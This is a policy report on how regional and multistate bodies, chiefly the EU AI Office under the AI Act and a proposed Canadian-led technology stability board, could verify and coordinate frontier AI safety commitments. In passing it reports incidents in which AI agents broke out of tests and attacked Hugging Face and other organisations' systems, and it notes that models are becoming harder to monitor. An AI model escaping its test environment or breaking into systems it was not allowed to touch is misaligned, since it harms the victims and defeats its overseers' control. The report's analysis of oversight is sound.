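# Regional and intermediate bodies as verifiers and coordinators of frontier AI safety commitments

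## What is promised, and what it takes to verify it for someone else

Frontier AI safety commitments are promises that someone will test the most capable AI models before release, guard them against theft, hold them back if they prove too dangerous, or report what goes wrong. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, have made such promises to the public since 2023, and governments have begun to make them to one another. Verification is any process that gives someone other than the promiser grounds to believe that the promiser is keeping its word. Coordination means getting several states or developers to share information, use common standards or act together when a danger appears. Several proposals would give one or both jobs to an intermediate body, an organisation that stands between those who rely on a commitment and those who must keep it. Such a body could be the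 European Union, a board of allied states, a United Nations agency or a standards authority run by the industry.

### The Seoul commitments

Developers made the broadest of these promises at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text that the British and South Korean governments announced. Nine were American, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The others included Mistral AI of France, Naver of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. By 7 February 2025, the list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had grown to twenty companies.

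AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, contains the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model reached one. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They would report publicly on how they were implementing these commitments, except where disclosure would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. To demonstrate how they were meeting the commitments, each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

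The commitments allow for an outside verifier but do not appoint one. If companies cannot publish some information, they should share it with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. Companies should also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging whether they keep the commitments.

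Volunteers have tracked the signatories' commitments instead. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, lists twelve published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the remaining signatories.

| Record at December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a frontier safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
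| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing governance practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Even a promise to publish a document by a certain date needs someone to judge whether it was kept. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty companies as having failed, which must include IBM and Samsung, whereas METR only describes what those two published. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in the evidence collected up to June 2026 for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

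Publishing a framework is also not enough to keep the promise. The Seoul text covers halting both development and deployment. By METR's tabulation, eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment, but only six do both. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria and found the commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to determine whether a company had kept them. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, if a framework sets no measurable threshold, even a verifier with full access to the company could not determine whether it had crossed one.

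Older pledges have a mixed record too. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research which found that companies did best on content provenance measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders can look for a watermark but can't inspect a company's internal security. The pattern may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if companies keep the promises that others can see.

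### A promise its maker can rewrite

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Under the policy's if-then rules, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a given capability level, such as being able to give real help with building a biological weapon. Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, and most readers took this to mean the company would pause if the protection was not ready.

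Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures. It still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it leads the field in highly capable models, it will hold back for as long as it believes the lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong case for having contained catastrophic risk, it will hold back until it matches them.

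Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post on the same day. It said that models had come close to the thresholds but no one could tell whether they had passed them, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that a company acting alone could not reach the highest levels of security. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept much of this. They point out that the old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote, and they would rather have a candid policy than a pledge that the company would not follow in practice. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they note that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

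How Anthropic made the change matters more here than whether the change was wise. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. No outsider has a vote. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post written from inside the company, says that Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise the RSP". By the end of May 2026 Anthropic had issued three further versions. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have likewise weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. With Anthropic, they make up four of the six companies whose frameworks had set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

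Whether Anthropic's new policy breaks its Seoul commitment is open to argument, and no one is responsible for deciding. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, which counts against the policy. But they also reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly, which Anthropic did.

Under its new policy, Anthropic will delay only if it knows where its competitors stand, and it concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell. A body that could vouch for one developer's safeguards to another would therefore supply the evidence that brings such conditional promises into force, and also check that they are kept. Anthropic writes that third parties governing all relevant developers would probably be the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into effect, with auditors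 and standards organisations as a stopgap.

### Who promised, and to whom

A developer's promise to the public is the weakest of the three things a verifier might have to check. The developer wrote it, may amend it, and is not accountable to anyone for keeping it. The verifier has to track changes to the promise as well as compare the developer's conduct with the version in force. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

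A legal duty removes some of the developer's discretion. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer still drafts the framework, but it may not go without one or ignore the one it has. The EU AI Act goes further. Under the Act, the verifier works for a public authority that can impose penalties, and its findings must withstand a challenge from the company.

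States' promises to other states are the least developed. At Seoul, ten states and the European Union adopted a declaration affirming their dedication to cooperation, which is reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The law firm Freshfields records that 27 states and the EU, without China, then set themselves the ambition of developing shared risk thresholds. Neither statement contains much that anyone could verify. A state could make a more checkable promise that no company on its territory will train a model above a certain size until it has passed a certain test. A verifier would then have to check both whether companies comply and whether the government makes them, and the government might have every reason to shield a national champion. Few states seem ready for that. The World Internet Conference, an international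 organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found most of them weaker on verification and compliance than on setting up institutions. The report calls for coordinated verification, so that others can check safety commitments, compare them and track them over time.

### Rule-maker, intermediary, target

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party to the usual model of regulation, in which a rule-maker sets rules to change a target's conduct. This intermediary works with the rule-maker to influence the target, for instance by inspecting, certifying, interpreting the rules or passing on information. A rule-maker brings one in to supply something it lacks, whether expertise, staff on the ground, independence, or standing with the people concerned. In the Seoul arrangement, the companies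 are the targets and also wrote the frameworks that bind them. No intermediary has been appointed, though non-profits sometimes take on the role without being asked.

An intermediary can fail by drifting from the goals of those it acts for. The rule-maker cannot watch everything the intermediary does, and the intermediary has its own interests in protecting its budget and reputation and avoiding conflict. An agency told to test whether models help weapon-makers might instead put its effort into general reports on AI, which are easier to write and offend no one. An intermediary that answers to many states with different aims has more room to drift.

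It can also fail by capture, when the target gains a hold over it through fees, future jobs, or control over who tests the next model. Anthropic recognises this danger in its rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and their revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. Yet Anthropic selects the reviewers, and it is required to call them in only when it judges a model to be highly capable and the public report to be significantly redacted.

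The remedies for drift and capture conflict with each other. Close control by a rule-maker limits drift, but it makes the intermediary look like that rule-maker's agent, so rival states would not rely on it. Distance from developers limits capture, but it deprives the intermediary of knowledge that only developers have. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calls for institutions that can verify commitments and resist capture by both companies and bureaucracies, but treats this as ideal rather than likely.

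Mengesha's main complaint is that companies' policies concentrate on preventing harm and cover little of how several parties should coordinate once prevention has failed. He proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would draw up scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file dated plans stating what would make them act and how. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis. The registry could be useful even if the authority had no right to inspect anyone, so a body without the power to verify commitments may still be able to coordinate.

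### What a body needs in order to act for others

A body that "represents" states or developers may hold any of three powers, which are easily confused. It may bind them, so that its signature creates obligations for them. It may speak for them, as a trade association does, stating a position that they remain free to abandon. Or it may inspect on their behalf and report what it saw. The European Union put its name to the Seoul Declaration alongside three of its own members, France, Germany and Italy. Because the declaration was a political statement, the Union spoke there without binding anyone. The essential power for verification is the power to inspect. A body can hold it without authority to commit any state or company to anything, just as an auditor can sign off a firm's accounts without authority to sell the firm.

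Three more terms recur in the dispute. A body's mandate is what it may demand, inspect, decide and publish. Its capacity is its ability to tell whether the promise is being kept, given its staff, money, computing power, secure facilities and methods. Its legitimacy depends on whether those who dislike its verdict have reason to accept its right to give one.

A body can have one of these and lack the others. Britain founded its AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to build expert capacity. Four leading developers agreed in November 2023 to let the institute test models before release, but it had no mandate to require this. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to provide access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

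Besides technical skill in testing, a verifier needs to be able to spot inconsistencies in what developers disclose, and to keep commercially sensitive figures secure while checking them. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that before a large training run, developers disclose its expected dates, the computing power and data it will use, and the capability they expect to result. These figures should roughly fit one another, because capability tends to grow with the resources used in training. If they don't fit, the verifier knows where to ask questions.

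There are four positions on who should do this work. Supporters of a regional regulator favour the European Union because it already has a law that binds any developer selling in its market and an office to supervise them. Others would create a board or agency of many states, because governments will not rely on a verifier in which they are not represented. A third group prefers an industry standards body and private auditors, who can draw on the companies' own expertise and revise their methods faster than a legislature can. Sceptics reply that only the host states, meaning those whose law and security services have direct power over the developers, can force a developer to give verifiers access. Today these are chiefly the United States and China.

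## The case for a regional regulator: the European Union

The European Union is the only regional body that can order a frontier developer to act and fine it for refusing. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office.

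Supporters of a regional regulator point out that the EU's AI Act is already law. The Commission doesn't need a new agreement among states, as an international board would, or an invitation from the company, as a private auditor does. It can also act without the consent of Washington or Beijing, because the Act's duties apply to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it has its headquarters. A developer in California or Hangzhou can escape these duties only by giving up a market of about 450 million people, and it can't rewrite them the way Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argues in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* that the Act gives innovators legal certainty as well as protecting the public.

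The Act requires all providers, meaning companies that put models on the market, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that releasing a model openly does not exempt its provider from these extra duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harms that include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. These overlap heavily with the harms developers promised at Seoul to guard against.

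There is a little evidence that the companies already treat the European Commission as an authority they must answer to. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers did not take effect until 2 August.

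### From an alert to a fine

The Act gives the Commission a series of escalating powers, and it may choose whether to use each one. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which advises the AI Office, can prompt the Commission to act by sending the Office a "qualified alert" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. A simple majority of members must agree, which means 31 votes if every seat is filled (SpringLex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). The Commission may then use its powers after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can also use them without an alert.

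Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may request the documents that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

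Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, if the company's answers are insufficient. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, even if the company's documentation is good. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can demand access to the model through an API, the interface other software uses to reach it, or through further technical means, including the source code.

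The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out how far that access extends. The Commission may ask for the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and may demand every level of access that the company's employees have. It may also make the company switch off any logging that would record the testers' work, so that the developer cannot learn what they were looking for. The Commission chooses the experts, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. It must consider any ownership or staff they share with providers, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The company may object to an expert but has no veto, whereas Anthropic picks its own reviewers under its policy.

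If the Commission finds a problem, Article 93 of the AI Act allows it to require a provider to meet its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so this power depends on its ability to test models. Article 93 does not require an evaluation before a withdrawal, only that the withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". A company told to withdraw a model without a test would probably dispute in court that the withdrawal met either condition.

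Under the same article, if a provider offers during a structured dialogue to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission may make that voluntary commitment binding. The provider can then no longer change the commitment on its own, and the Commission may reopen a closed case if the provider breaks it. The implementing regulation adds interim measures. The Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement.

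Fines are the last rung. By the text of ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information, answers falsely, disobeys a measure or refuses access to a model. If *T* is the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, then:

maximum fine = the higher of 3% × *T* and €15 million

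For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of that, or €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the fixed sum of €15 million applies instead, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to 15% of a year's sales. Because the calculation uses worldwide turnover, a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by earning little in Europe.

A large developer could survive a fine of that size. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), thinks the greater risk is an order to stop using a system until the company can prove that it complies. He expects corrective orders to outnumber big fines in the first year.

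Enforcement is slow. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* records that the Court has unlimited jurisdiction over penalties, so it can change the amount of a fine as well as cancel it. The EU's supporters see the right of appeal as an advantage, because a company can challenge the Commission's decision but would have no such recourse against a volunteer's scorecard.

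### How the Code of Practice makes duties checkable

A duty to "assess and mitigate" risks is hard to enforce, because almost any company can claim to have done it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025, turns such duties into actions that have a deadline or produce a document. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show compliance with the Act in another way. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The table below lists some of the Code's measures, as described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

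| Duty under the Act | What signatories of the Code promise |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that no model has yet reached; add safety margins; go ahead with development or release only if the risk is acceptable |
| Show how they do so | Confirm a safety framework at least two weeks before release; give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days; submit a report on the model before releasing it |
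| Test the model | Run lighter evaluations at trigger points fixed in advance; give independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions, including some with minimal safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is available |
| Report serious incidents | Meet deadlines that depend on severity, such as two days where critical infrastructure is affected |
| Keep documentation | Complete a standard form before release and keep it for at least ten years |

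An official can check several of these without access to the model, for example by confirming that a report arrived before the release. The measurable tiers also address the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found in the Seoul frameworks. But signatories still set the tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, so the AI Office can more easily hold a company to the company's own standard than show that the standard is too low.

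*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that matters for frontier safety. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with the Act and must find its own way to prove that it does. Mistral's signature is notable because it had published no framework under its Seoul commitment. The Code requires one for any Mistral model in the systemic-risk class, and the AI Office can read it in full, though the public may see only a summary.

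### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Within a month of gaining its powers, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, including some in China. In remarks quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, spokesman Thomas Regnier called the requests the Commission's first enforcement actions under the Act, but he would not name the recipients.

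According to Mätzler, a lawyer at a firm that represents model providers, the requests went out on 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). An article on the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August. That is too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had already been sent. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Virkkunen published that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

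There is similar confusion about whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Regnier used the same phrase. In the part of the Act that deals with AI systems (finished products rather than the models inside them), a "simple" request creates no obligation to reply. Article 91, which governs models, makes no such distinction. A provider that receives a request "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows fines for ignoring one. A request under Article 91 is therefore binding, whatever its title.

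Some requests concerned safety and security, including how companies use outside evaluators and monitor their models after release. Others concerned copyright and missing summaries of training content. Regnier gave "more than 30" as the total for both kinds, while Mondaq's article applies the figure to the copyright requests alone. Either way, the number of companies that had to explain their safety measures may be well below 30.

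On Friday 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many had happened, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

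As of early December 2026, there was no public record of the Commission evaluating a model under Article 92, ordering a corrective measure or fining a model provider. In November it was still analysing the answers to its August requests. This slow start fits the Commission's policy, reported in CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, of talking to companies first and using formal powers when talking is not enough. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to act early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to "set the tone for years", and the six-month mark falls at the start of February 2027.

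### Relying on what companies declare

Critics object that the Commission relies mostly on what developers choose to tell it. They could point to its position before August. In May 2026, it welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to a new model, but its talks with Anthropic had not produced access to another, Mythos. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that European regulators depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

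The law has since changed that. A company that refuses access or gives a false answer now risks a fine, and the Commission has other sources of information. Employees and contractors can report violations anonymously through a secure inbox, and businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain about its provider. The general complaints form open to the public does not cover model providers' duties. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

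These powers answer the objection in law, but there is no public sign yet that the Commission has used the most important one, the power to evaluate. Staffing may be one constraint. According to the count Soares obtained, the AI Office has 38 people on its safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The incidents also exposed a problem that penalties for lying do not address. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A developer can therefore answer every question honestly and still misinform the Commission, unless someone else examines the model and the records of what it did.

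### American trade pressure

Most frontier developers that sell in Europe are American, so a serious penalty under the Act would probably fall on an American company. The US government might respond as it did after the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission also negotiates trade for the member states, so the same institution would decide whether to fine OpenAI and have to deal with a retaliatory tariff.

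The Google case is also the best reply. The Commission imposed a penalty larger than the €600 million in the example above, despite the Trump administration's growing criticism of its digital rules. etailment reports that Google changed its search results in September to stop favouring its own services. American politics may be shifting too. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, and several American states are themselves investigating AI companies.

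Because the Act lets the Commission choose whether to take each step, trade pressure could work by making it slower to move from questions to evaluations. This would be hard to detect, since a case the Commission never opens is less visible than a fine it imposes despite threats. The public record so far is consistent with either ordinary care or caution about Washington. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups raised a related worry, writing that the credibility of the whole regime depends on the Commission using penalties where appropriate.

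### Models that never reach the European market

The hardest objection to answer is that a developer could avoid the Act's duties, which depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, by keeping the model out of Europe and using or selling it only in the United States. On internal use, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, cites Recital 97 of the Act, which exempts a company's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. This exemption is little help to a frontier developer, because the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. There is also a gap in timing, because providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

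Supporters reply that few developers can afford to stay out of the European market. Frontier models are expensive to train, and withholding one from European customers means giving up part of the return. Virkkunen argues that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the Code does require signatories to assess risks during development, before a model is on sale. The Commission has also been able to question OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during testing, because both companies sell other models in Europe and want to keep doing so.

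This gives the Commission real influence over a model that a company plans to put on the European market, but much less over one that the company keeps outside Europe for its own research or for its home government. A withdrawal order would take a model away from Europeans but still leave them exposed to it, because the developer could keep running it elsewhere, and an AI agent can attack a computer in Paris from a data centre in Texas. The EU can therefore check the promises that developers make about what they sell there, but it has no comparable power to check a promise to stop training a dangerous model.

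### Is the Act enough?

In October 2026, Virkkunen said that the EU had enough tools to deal with the risks of AI systems that escape control, Arab48 reported. She pointed to the Act's coverage of the whole AI life cycle, the advice of the 60 experts on the scientific panel, and the Commission's guidance to companies on evaluating their models.

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain expressed greater concern in an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. The members of the European Parliament Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that systemic risk changed dramatically in 2026, as the newest models became capable of dangerous cyberattacks and as out-of-control AI systems attacked European computer systems.

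Much of the letter is about using the law that Virkkunen defends. It urges the Commission to follow up its information requests with every power it has, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies report, such as their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. All this, it argues, would benefit European companies. The disagreement with Virkkunen is therefore less about the text of the Act than about whether the Commission has the will and the means to apply it. On the evidence up to early December, the letter's position is stronger, because the Commission has strong legal powers but has yet to show that it can establish a fact about a frontier model that the developer did not supply.

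The letter's remaining request, which goes beyond the Act, is for the EU to support the international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed. Virkkunen is also pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, on the grounds that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

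## The case for a board or agency of many states

When an AI agent breaks into a computer abroad, the company that runs the agent answers to one government and the victim lives under another. The European Commission can question the company if it sells models in Europe, but a government outside the Union has no right to see the answers. Supporters of a body run by many states want to close this gap. They argue that governments will share warnings more readily with an organisation they help run, and will trust its findings more.

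Supporters of a board or agency of many states disagree about who should belong to it. Canada is promoting a technology stability board, which would probably start with a small group of allies. Norway and Finland have gathered support for a proposal addressed to every member of the United Nations.

### A stability board for technology

In September 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, backed the idea of an international body for AI safety modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). He became the FSB's chairman in November 2011 and later began a second three-year term, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*.

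The G20 group of large economies founded the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the global financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors from about two dozen jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the EU, together with organisations such as the International Monetary Fund. They decide by consensus. Members agree to adopt international financial standards and to undergo peer reviews of how well they have done so. In each review, officials from several members study one country or compare all members on one topic, and the FSB publishes the results. The FSB's charter creates no legal obligations, so a government that ignores a recommendation faces no penalty, though it risks embarrassment and the distrust of investors.

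A board's recommendations can still bind companies if its members turn them into rules. Each year the Financial Stability Board publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and national supervisors make those banks hold extra capital. A technology board could similarly list the AI models that need the strictest safeguards and leave its members to enforce those safeguards.

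The FSB's recent work on AI gives an idea of how fast it works. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 practices for financial institutions that adopt AI, and "strongly encouraged" their boards and senior managers to refer to them. It published the final report about four months later, on 15 October. In that time, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), it also withdrew earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that AI agents do not reason like humans.

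The United States helped lead this work. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee responsible, and in her *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (Bowman, 2026) she called the report a "U.S. G-20 deliverable". An American administration that opposes AI regulation evidently accepts an international body that gives voluntary advice to banks, but it may not accept one that judges American models. The 12 practices were easier to accept because the FSB did not design them to address frontier models' risks directly, as FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) points out.

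Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said on 22 September that the technology stability board would evaluate models before their release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. This role is more ambitious than that of the FSB, which does not inspect banks or approve their products before sale. National supervisors inspect banks, and the FSB reviews whether governments have given those supervisors good rules.

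Canada could resolve the mismatch by having national AI safety institutes, some of which already test models jointly, run the tests while the board sets common methods and reviews their work. This would be close to how the FSB works. But the FSB can leave inspection to its members because their supervisors can order a bank to show its records, and few governments outside the EU have a comparable power over a frontier developer. Alternatively, the board could test models itself. It would then need its own staff, secure computers and agreements with developers, and its members would have to agree on who decides whether a model has failed. If they kept the FSB's rule of consensus, a developer's home government could block a finding that the developer's model had failed.

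Andrew Bailey, head of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). In November he called for greater international cooperation to test new models (Smout and Piper, *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI*).

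Canada has not yet created the board. Solomon discussed it with his G7 counterparts in September, a few days after convening a meeting of G20 ministers on AI safety. According to Global News (2026), he told reporters on 3 December that "we need to set something up very quickly", but did not directly answer when they asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical. He said only that Canada was working with its allies.

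### Access that Washington controls

The idea of a small group goes back at least to the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026. At a closed lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a US-led international coalition on AI rules, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead it (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum with shared testing standards and expert reviews of what AI systems can do.

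A coalition of this type would have the advantage that its members already exchange secrets and include the country where most frontier developers are based. But the week before the summit, President Trump had told Anthropic to block foreigners from its most advanced models on national security grounds. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the G7 then had to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme so that allied countries or companies could use them. If Washington can shut out its allies at short notice, a board of those allies would have access to American models only as long as Washington allowed it.

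### Britain as an honest broker

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, hopes to bring the rival powers together. In a speech to the UN on 22 September, he presented Britain as an "honest broker" and promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. Like Carney, he drew on the financial crisis. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) quotes him recalling that in 2008 the G20 formed small working groups that agreed on principles for each country to put into effect.

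Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards he proposed. Humans would keep control of AI systems, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how companies manage those risks, and the public would share in the benefits. Britain's AI safety institute, UK AISI, is to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

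The G20 is an attractive forum because the United States and China both belong to it. Britain hopes to use its presidency to further dialogue between them, according to Báo Mới's *Anh muốn đưa quản trị AI thành trọng tâm nhiệm kỳ*. The group's past work on AI gives mixed grounds for optimism. *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their treatment of AI. Turobov takes this as a sign that the G20 has shielded AI governance from other disputes. But diplomats word communiqués to avoid offence, so the absence of such language is weak evidence that governments are cooperating. The best-known product of those years, the G20 AI Principles of 2019, is explicitly non-binding.

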